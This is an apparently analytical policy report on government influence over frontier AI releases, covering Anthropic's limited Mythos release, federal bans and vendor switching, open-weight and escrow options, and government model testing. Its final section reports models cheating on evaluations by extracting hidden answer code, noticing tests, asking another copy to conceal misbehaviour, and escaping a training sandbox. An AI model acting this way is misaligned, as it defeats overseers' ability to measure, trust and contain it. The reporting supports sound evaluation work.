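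Still, Anthropic could afford to wait. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The directors may therefore delay a model for the public's sake, but their duty doesn't specify how much profit they should give up. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That position is understandable because a company that waits alone takes the whole financial loss while its rivals gain the customers.

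### The Pentagon's 30 days

The Pentagon, the largest military customer, wants new models faster than most civilian offices could adopt them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, which also demanded "any lawful use" terms, tells the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to put the latest models into service within 30 days of public release. The Department of War (2026) makes meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline binds officials rather than developers, but a vendor that can't prepare a version for military networks that quickly will be at a disadvantage when it next competes for a contract.

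Hegseth justified the hurry by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate when those steps slow experiments and fielding. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. A 30-day target leaves less time to check updates for tampering, which his department warned about two months later.

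Other parts of the government work on different schedules. In the first half of 2026, an agency that took four months to approve a model would have seen two or three new record holders released in that time. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, leads the pre-release reviews under Executive Order 14409, so one part of the department may be delaying a model's release while another counts the days after it.

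Defenders of computer networks want to get a new model as early as possible and want everyone else to get it as late as possible, which a single release date can't provide.

### A model Anthropic chose not to release

Anthropic tried to meet defenders' needs in how it timed the release of Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, and said in the same post that it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty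 line five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers and users, so the people who maintain important software needed a head start. It gave them one through Project Glasswing, which had 11 outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

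The choice of partners made sense as a way to protect many people quickly, because a fix from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can reach millions of computers whose owners have never heard of Glasswing. But three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. No outside body had approved the selection criteria or could hear an appeal from an organisation that Anthropic turned down.

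### Who had to wait

Access to Anthropic's Mythos was uneven even within the US government. The NSA was among the unnamed organisations that had it, according to a source for Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, had no access two weeks after the launch (Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). American officials had meanwhile called in the heads of major banks to warn them about the model, as heise online's *Anthropic* recounts, but CISA, which would ordinarily advise those banks on their defences, could not try it.

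Britain's cyber authorities said they had access to Anthropic's model through the AI Security Institute, which has no statutory power over developers, while most of the rest of Europe waited. The Decoder cites a Politico survey of eight national cyber agencies. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and that agency had not been able to test the model. In May a European Commission spokesman said the Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. By then OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's powers under the AI Act did not begin until August 2, and even with them it might have struggled to demand access to a model that Anthropic had not put on the general market.

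Anthropic may not have been free to grant the Commission access. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* asserts that the White House controlled access outside the United States and that the Commission was told to seek American permission. If so, the government was already using Glasswing as a tool of foreign policy in the spring, before officials openly helped choose early users that summer. A claim this large needs more support than a single technology news site. Anthropic has acknowledged only that it discussed the model with US officials.

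Access to Mythos widened at the start of June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access. A day later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, bringing the total to roughly 200. Some early users kept access to the Mythos preview after the Commerce Department's order of June 12 took newer Anthropic models offline, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

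Small operators were left out almost by design, because Anthropic looked for partners whose failure would be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A town's water company can't meet that test. It benefits if its software supplier is a partner, but nobody scans the systems it has set up itself. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so 200 partners were at most about 0.1 percent of them. In October it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

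The head start let Anthropic and its partners find more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that progress was now limited by how fast people could check, disclose and repair them. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that Mythos caused much of the increase, though other AI tools were improving too. Disclosed flaws still have to be repaired, and publishing them can help attackers find machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

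### What does a month cost?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue allows a rough estimate of what a delay costs a developer. The quarter had 92 days, so revenue averaged about $185 million a day. Suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent from its first day on sale. The 10 percent is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to scale, and no company has published such a figure. The cost of a delay is then:

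daily revenue × 10 percent × days of delay

For 30 days, the cost is $185 million × 0.1 × 30, or about $550 million. This is about 3 percent of the quarter's revenue and slightly less than Anthropic gave up through price cuts and discounts. If the model would raise revenue by 20 percent instead of 10, the cost would double.

A delay can also be measured in capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 30-day delay corresponds to about 1.2 points (14 × 30 ÷ 365). The government's request delayed the open launch of GPT-5.6 by 12 days, and the table also shows what a delay of that length would mean for a company of Anthropic's size.

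| Delay | Revenue forgone, if the model adds 10% | Progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | about $220 million | 0.5 points |
| 30 days | about $550 million | 1.2 points |
| 90 days | about $1.7 billion | 3.5 points |

For comparison, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 1.2 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, the previous leader on the index. A 90-day delay corresponds to slightly more than the 3.2 points that GPT-5.5 Pro gained over GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about six points wide, so a month's progress is too small to measure reliably between two models, though users may notice it in a particular task.

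The revenue figures could overstate the loss, because serving fewer customers uses less computing power and some customers would buy a month later. If all of Anthropic's computing costs rose and fell with sales, the 30-day loss would shrink to about $230 million, but much of that capacity is already under contract, so the savings would be smaller.

The estimate could also be much too low, because it ignores customers who leave for a rival and stay. Each percentage point of growth in the third quarter was worth about $116 million to Anthropic. A delay that reduced its growth by five points would double the 30-day loss. This is why developers care so much about whether a delay applies to everyone. If all the leading companies wait 30 days, each loses some sales but keeps its position relative to the others.

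### Does waiting help foreign rivals?

Opponents of government review say that a delay lets China catch up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index when the top score was Fable 5's 162.5. At 14 points a year, that 5.2-point gap is a little over four months of progress. A 30-day delay to every American model would close nearly a quarter of the gap, and a 90-day delay would close about two thirds.

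But delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay progress. Before a model is released, its developer can keep training the next one, and staff can use the unreleased model to help. Foreign laboratories can't train their own models on its answers until they have access to it. A delay therefore mostly narrows the gap between the products that customers can buy, which matters if a bank in Brazil chooses a Chinese model and builds its systems around it. Lost revenue does reduce what a developer can spend on research, but not by much, since $550 million is under 1 percent of what Anthropic must pay for computing and infrastructure within a year. The argument about China is much stronger against delays to training or internal use, and against repeating a review for every small update.

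Releasing a model can also harm the public. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors criminals and other hostile users have already carried out high-profile cyberattacks with AI's help. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that launches early collects the extra revenue, while hospitals, banks and their customers would bear most of the damage from an attack.

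Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. That is about $41 billion every 30 days. If launching a model a month early raised cybercrime by 1.3 percent during that month, the damage would equal the $550 million that the developer gained. Nobody has measured how any one model affects cybercrime, so the effect could be far smaller or larger. This comparison also leaves out what millions of honest users would lose by waiting.

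It also leaves out what happens after the month. If nobody repairs anything in the meantime, the delay only postpones the attacks. A delay helps most when defenders have the model, know what to fix and have the staff to fix it, which is roughly what Glasswing set out to arrange. By late May repairs had become the bottleneck, so a longer wait without more people to check and install fixes would have helped less and less. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which limits how long holding back can help.

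### Hurried tests and voluntary restraint

The best-known reports of shortened tests concern OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and that some staff felt under pressure. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days for checks that had once taken months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may well speed up tests a computer can score, but people looking for unexpected behaviour still need time with the model.

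The evidence about Anthropic is circumstantial. On June 2, 2026, the company wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Seven days later it launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The long testing before the launch shows that work on the safeguards must have begun before that week, and the earlier statement may simply have been cautious. But OpenAI had led Epoch AI's index since December and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so Anthropic had commercial reasons not to wait for a second opinion on whether the safeguards were good enough.

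Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company holding back a model without being asked. The model had the highest scores yet on a range of coding tests, but Anthropic kept it from nearly all its paying customers for two months, until it released Fable 5. Anthropic also benefited from the decision. It got enormous publicity, and a model with few users needs less computing power, which Anthropic was buying at a premium by the summer. Those benefits probably made restraint easier, but they don't explain why Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of use to find bugs in other companies' software.

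Companies had less to lose by holding back earlier models, and their restraint did not always last. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that was weak by later standards, for about nine months because it feared misuse. OpenAI had no large business to protect at the time. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not release it to the public as a general product, partly because executives worried that wrong answers would hurt the company's reputation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a little over two months later.

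## How dependent are public bodies on a few vendors?

A public body that dislikes a vendor's schedule or terms can leave if it has another model to switch to. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Several civilian agencies cut off Claude the same day and reported little disruption. The Pentagon, which used Claude for classified work, took about seven months to do so. American agencies could switch to other American companies, but most governments have no frontier developer at home, so they depend on both the vendor and its government.

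### What agencies did within days

The General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies, on the day of the order. The Office of Personnel Management also blocked Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," according to the record summarised in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Over the next week, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work using Claude. GSA also ended its government-wide discount agreement with Anthropic and removed the company from its main purchasing list, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

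The table draws on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which looked at what some of these agencies had been doing with Claude.

| Body | Use of Claude | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by roughly 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with tests of xAI's Grok |
| State Department | One of several models behind StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | The other models in StateChat |
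| OPM | Early trials of summarising and drafting | OPM expected no effect on its work |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | No clear alternative at the time |

A Treasury spokesman said the engineers' move had "proceeded easily." He had an obvious reason to say this after a presidential order, but the claim is plausible because several companies sell good coding tools and an engineer can start using a new one in an afternoon. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services still had ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

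OPM stopped using Claude easily because it had barely started. Systems that agencies had built on Claude were harder to replace, and the health department told its divisions to identify those systems and possible substitutes but not to change anything yet. Judge Rita Lin blocked the order on March 26, so the civilian agencies never had to show that they could rebuild these systems in six months.

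Some agencies may not have known how much they relied on Anthropic. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude. Veterans Affairs reviewed possible cyberattacks with a product from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon's cloud, so an official looking for contracts with Anthropic would not have found this use.

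### Why the military got six months

The military was fighting Iran when Trump and Hegseth gave it six months to stop using Claude, which was already part of many of its systems. Amodei wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat operations, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

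Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, turned the six months into a 180-day deadline in an early March memo that covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to CBS News, she said she would consider exemptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists." This allowed for the possibility that some military work could not continue without the company, which the department had just called a security risk.

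The deadline then moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27 and Davies's first memo gave staff until September 2. A second memo, dated April 2, restarted the 180 days and moved the date to September 29, according to Breaking Defense (2026). It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. (Lin had issued her injunction a week earlier.)

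Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the missed August target to the number of systems that contained Claude.

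### What replacement cost

Seven months is near the middle of the early estimates. People familiar with the dispute said in February that regaining an equally powerful tool on classified networks could take three months, or twelve or more (Defense One, *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). The head of one contractor, RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). The Pentagon was faster than that and may have shortened its usual checks, since Hegseth had created a board in January that could waive any requirement not set by statute. A peacetime agency without that power would probably need longer.

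The Pentagon has not published a total for its spending on these vendors, and most of the public figures are ceilings on what it may spend. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each received an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, or up to $800 million together. Palantir's contracts related to Maven have a potential value of more than $1 billion, and Air Force Times cites a source who said the company would have to rebuild parts of the software. Civilian purchases could be tiny by comparison. The State Department's consular bureau placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February, days or weeks before the ban.

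Staff lost some capability at first. One Pentagon official said people were searching large datasets by hand in Excel, which they had previously used Claude to do. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some users delayed the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement.

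By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to present the change as a success. The comparison may also have been unfair if the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude after the ban while its replacements were up to date. Still, his account is plausible, because OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index for much of that period.

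Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which couldn't connect to an inbox or let staff build agents, limits that a better model would not have fixed.

### Where the dependence came from

Replacing the model itself is quick, but adapting everything people have built around it is harder. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it is "simple to swap out the models." But Maven used prompts and automated tasks that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data. For each use, staff also had to rearrange the data going into the model and check that the new model behaved as expected.

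In February Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. One reason, a defence official told Defense One, was that Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, while OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft's and xAI with Oracle's. The Pentagon's reliance on Amazon for storage and computing therefore favoured Claude. Newcomers could not catch up quickly either, since the government had taken 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance.

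Switching models also disrupts staff habits, which is harder to see in a budget. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people learn through use which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worries that during a switch people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. Users who had adapted most closely to Claude are most at risk. An agency can shorten the adjustment by testing the new model on the agency's own cases and telling staff where it fails, but they will still need time to learn which of its answers to check.

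There were also few suppliers. Before the ban, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official had conceded Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. By autumn, rivals had evidently closed that gap for most military work.

### A dollar per agency

Low introductory prices helped models spread through civilian agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1 per agency, under the GSA's OneGov programme. Google then offered its products for 47 cents per agency, and xAI for 42 cents.

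A vendor that charges an agency $1 a year gives up revenue to get the agency's staff used to its product. Suppose that the agency has 10,000 users and that the normal price is $30 per person per month, roughly what vendors charged small businesses in 2025. When the offer ended, the agency's annual bill would rise from $1 to $3.6 million. Suppose also that each user would need 20 hours, at $60 an hour, to learn a new vendor's product and rebuild their work in it. Switching would then cost $12 million in staff time, so the vendor could charge up to $12 million more than an equally good rival over the life of the next contract before the agency would save money by leaving. These figures are invented, but they show why the cost of switching can matter more than the licence fee when an agency chooses whether to stay with a vendor.

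Cheap offers do less harm when an agency accepts several of them. If staff use two or three products from the start, they learn what each does well, and no vendor can rely on the effort of learning a new product to keep the agency as a customer. An agency should also agree the second-year price before it builds anything important on a vendor's product.

### The agencies that came back for Mythos

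Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order. According to press reports in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was soon preparing rules that would let agencies use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy it. In early March, NASA had been cutting off access to Anthropic's services. Senior White House officials met Amodei on April 17 to discuss working together.

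Lin's injunction had by then removed the legal obstacle for civilian agencies, but not for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Officials wanted Mythos because few if any other models were as good at finding software flaws. For coding help or document summaries, they could choose among several vendors and punish one of them without losing much.

### When the vendor's government can cut the service

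Almost every government outside the United States and China gets its frontier models from abroad. These governments can negotiate with a vendor, but the vendor has to obey its home government. After the US Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, no foreign ministry's contract with Anthropic could have kept the models running.

The 18 days of controls probably did little harm to foreign users. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have built anything important on it, and Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed available. Americans lost access too. A government that had run a public service on the model for a year would have lost far more.

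The way access returned is more worrying for foreign governments. Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, but only for organisations that the US commerce secretary had approved. A foreign hospital system that wanted to use the model to check its networks would have needed the secretary's approval as well as Anthropic's. A future order might also shut out only foreigners, now that Anthropic may collect data on users' nationality.

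Writing from India, Reddy argues that American control over early access makes it much less certain who will get frontier models. He also mentions proposals for the US government to take ownership stakes in the developers. If that happened, a foreign customer could hardly keep a dispute with Washington separate from its contract with the vendor.

The European Union, Britain and India were all trying to reduce their dependence before June, in different ways:

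- The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for "AI gigafactories," very large computing centres that public and private investors would pay for together. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with Mistral, a French developer whose models it can run on French systems.
- Britain has stayed close to the American companies. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the main website for public services. It has also promised to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.
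- India approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion over five years in 2024. It offers researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips and supports Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, which trains models for Indian languages.

Britain's approach gives it the best models but the least protection. Civil servants working on the GOV.UK assistant are supposed to learn to maintain it themselves, which would reduce their need for Anthropic's engineers but not for an American model. In return, Britain can offer developers the work of its AI Security Institute, which finds weaknesses they want to know about. Few other governments have such good testers.

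### Buying from several vendors

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company can change every month. On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), to put AI on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

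The State Department's experience supports this remedy. StateChat already used several models, so officials could remove one and keep the service running. To have this flexibility, an agency has to test every important task on at least two models and avoid features that only one vendor offers. It also has to use the second model regularly, because a contract for a product nobody has tried is a weak fallback.

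A public body that uses models from several vendors can still depend on a single company to connect them. StateChat and Maven both rely on Palantir, for example, and replacing it may be harder than replacing any of the models. Foreign governments have a bigger problem if all their vendors are American. A ministry in Delhi that buys from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is protected if one of them fails or raises its prices, but the US Commerce Department could send all three a letter restricting their sales to India.

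### Running open-weight models in-house

A government can run a downloaded open-weight model for as long as it likes, whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) calculates the lag from benchmark scores published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. By this measure, on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A government that rules out Chinese models for security reasons would therefore have to accept about twice the lag.

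For much office work, it hardly matters that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. NASA's 2025 inventory listed Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, for both of its chatbots. Agencies that take months to approve each new version are already used to working with old ones. But an open-weight model would need approval too, so that delay would add to its existing lag.

| Task | Does a lag of three to six months matter? |
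|---|---|
| Summaries, translation, drafting | Very little, since older models already do these well |
| Help with benefit or permit decisions | Very little; a stable, well-tested version is more useful than a newer one |
| Writing software | Somewhat, because engineers must correct more of the weaker model's work |
| Intelligence analysis in wartime | It depends on what the enemy is using |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | A great deal, because attackers may have a stronger model |

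The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, where it does the most harm. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that field. Developers also reserve some of their strongest models for selected partners, so open-weight models may be even further behind the strongest model that exists.

Even when a model's weights are free, running it requires expensive computers. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill about 500 gigabytes, so the model needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A suitable server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a defence ministry can easily afford but is hard to justify for an office that was paying $18,960. The government also has to supply its own filters, security staff and tests, including tests for hidden behaviour that someone may have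 trained into the model.

Public bodies can keep using an open-weight model they have already downloaded, but their access to future versions is less certain. Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private after years of publishing others, and China has proposed export licences that could cover new open-weight releases. An open-weight model is therefore a good emergency reserve, but a government that relies on regular upgrades still depends on foreign developers to publish them.

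### Public computers and public models

Public computing centres let governments run open-weight models without renting servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips. It could in principle run 681 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2, using eight chips per copy, though researchers need the machine for other work.

Governments would struggle to match what companies spend on training frontier models. Anthropic alone must pay $70 billion for computing and infrastructure within a year. The EU's €20 billion gigafactory fund is about a third of that, for a project lasting several years, and India's entire five-year programme would cover about a week of Anthropic's bill. Most of the chips also come from Nvidia, an American company. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many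 advanced chips countries such as India and Switzerland could buy. The Trump administration dropped it before it took effect, but a future administration could issue a similar one.

Switzerland has nevertheless built a public model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to anyone. The larger version has 70 billion weights, about a fourteenth as many as Kimi K2, and was well behind the frontier when it came out. But officials can find out what went into it, and it covers languages that commercial developers tend to neglect. A court or a school system may value these advantages more than raw ability. A public model of this size can't replace Mythos for a cyber agency. A government that wanted a public model capable of that would probably have to share the cost with many others.

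### A copy held in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party keeps a copy of the vendor's product and hands it to the customer if certain things happen, such as the vendor going bankrupt or ending the service. Companies have long done this with the source code of important software. For an AI model, the third party would hold the weights, the software needed to run them and tested instructions.

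Keeping a copy of a model in escrow suits a customer that worries more about suddenly losing access than about the model gradually becoming outdated. The Pentagon's move away from Claude shows why a copy is useful, because the model could keep running on the department's own systems for months while staff prepared the replacements. Most civilian agencies had only hosted access, which ended as soon as an administrator blocked it.

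Developers have good reasons to refuse to place model weights in escrow. Each extra copy is another that a foreign intelligence service could steal. The customer would also need enough computers on standby to run the model at short notice. A developer might accept escrow for an older model, which would be less valuable to a thief and still good enough to keep a benefits office running.

Foreign governments would also have to consider where the third party keeps the copy. If it were in the United States, handing over the weights would be an export, and the Commerce Department has much stronger authority over weights than it can claim over hosted use. A copy in the customer's own country would be safer, but American law might still forbid the release, and the third party would then have to decide which government to obey. Only a copy that the customer already holds and can run would avoid that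 choice.

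## Do governments know enough, and reach far enough, to use these powers well?

Government testers can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a new model within weeks, but they can't show in that time that the model is safe. They also depend on the developer for much of what they examine. A test just before release comes too late for risks that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the company itself decided to stop and restart its work. Developers have begun to give private assessors internal access, mostly on terms the developers can change.

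### What happens in a government test

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It appears to include tests done after release, and averages about two a month since OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI has published only a few of the results.

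Government testing bodies have little money by the industry's standards. Britain's AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million in 2025. Anthropic took in about twice that annual budget on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the office that became CAISI. Liu (2026) writes in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that agencies often have too few resources, or are too far removed from industry, to supply the expertise needed to regulate AI.

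Testers usually measure a model's abilities and attack its safeguards separately. They test abilities with exam questions, hacking challenges or a simulated company network to break into. According to NIST, developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards for these tests, so that a refusal doesn't hide an ability. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

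The published results are quite specific. In December 2024 the American and British institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they compared it with. A month earlier they had reported that known tricks got past most of the built-in safeguards they tested in a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale, and the testers warned that they had limited time and resources.

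Tests are most useful when they find something the developer can fix. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, so no official had to decide whether the product was too dangerous to sell.

Realistic tests carry some risk. The British institute let OpenAI models use the internet during a simulated attack, with the hacking filters off, so they could look for tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI later listed this test among the incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations.

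The testers' dependence on the developer is easiest to see in a private test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed what OpenAI provided for its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol:

- access to the final version through OpenAI's servers, and to a second version without the usual guardrails;
- the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering;
- a guide to setting up the software in which the model performs tasks;
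- answers to a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims.

The European Commission has a right of access to a model's weights, but it would need the developer's explanations to make sense of them. A government tester without legal powers needs similar help and can't easily check whether the explanations are complete.

### Can testers judge a model in a month?

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government gets up to 30 days with a model. That is enough time to run hundreds of tasks, but the results may not show how capable the model is. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely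 on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the test to measure reliably |

If officials had set a limit of 100 hours, the same test would have put GPT-5.6 Sol either well below it or far above it, depending on the scoring rule. METR considered none of the numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on the developer's own figures, which an independent test was supposed to replace.

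A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because testers may not elicit the most a model can do. Getting a model to break into a simulated network proves that it can, but after a failed attempt, somebody with better tools may still succeed next month. OpenAI explains that performance depends on both the model and its harness, the software that manages its tools and memory. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

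Models have also become better at noticing that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI's incident reports included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't show whether the developer has solved the problem or the model is hiding it better, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

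More time would help answer some questions. For example, testing whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work takes volunteers, a real laboratory and probably months. But a longer review of the finished model would not reveal how the company trained it or what happened when staff used it.

### Turning a finding into a decision

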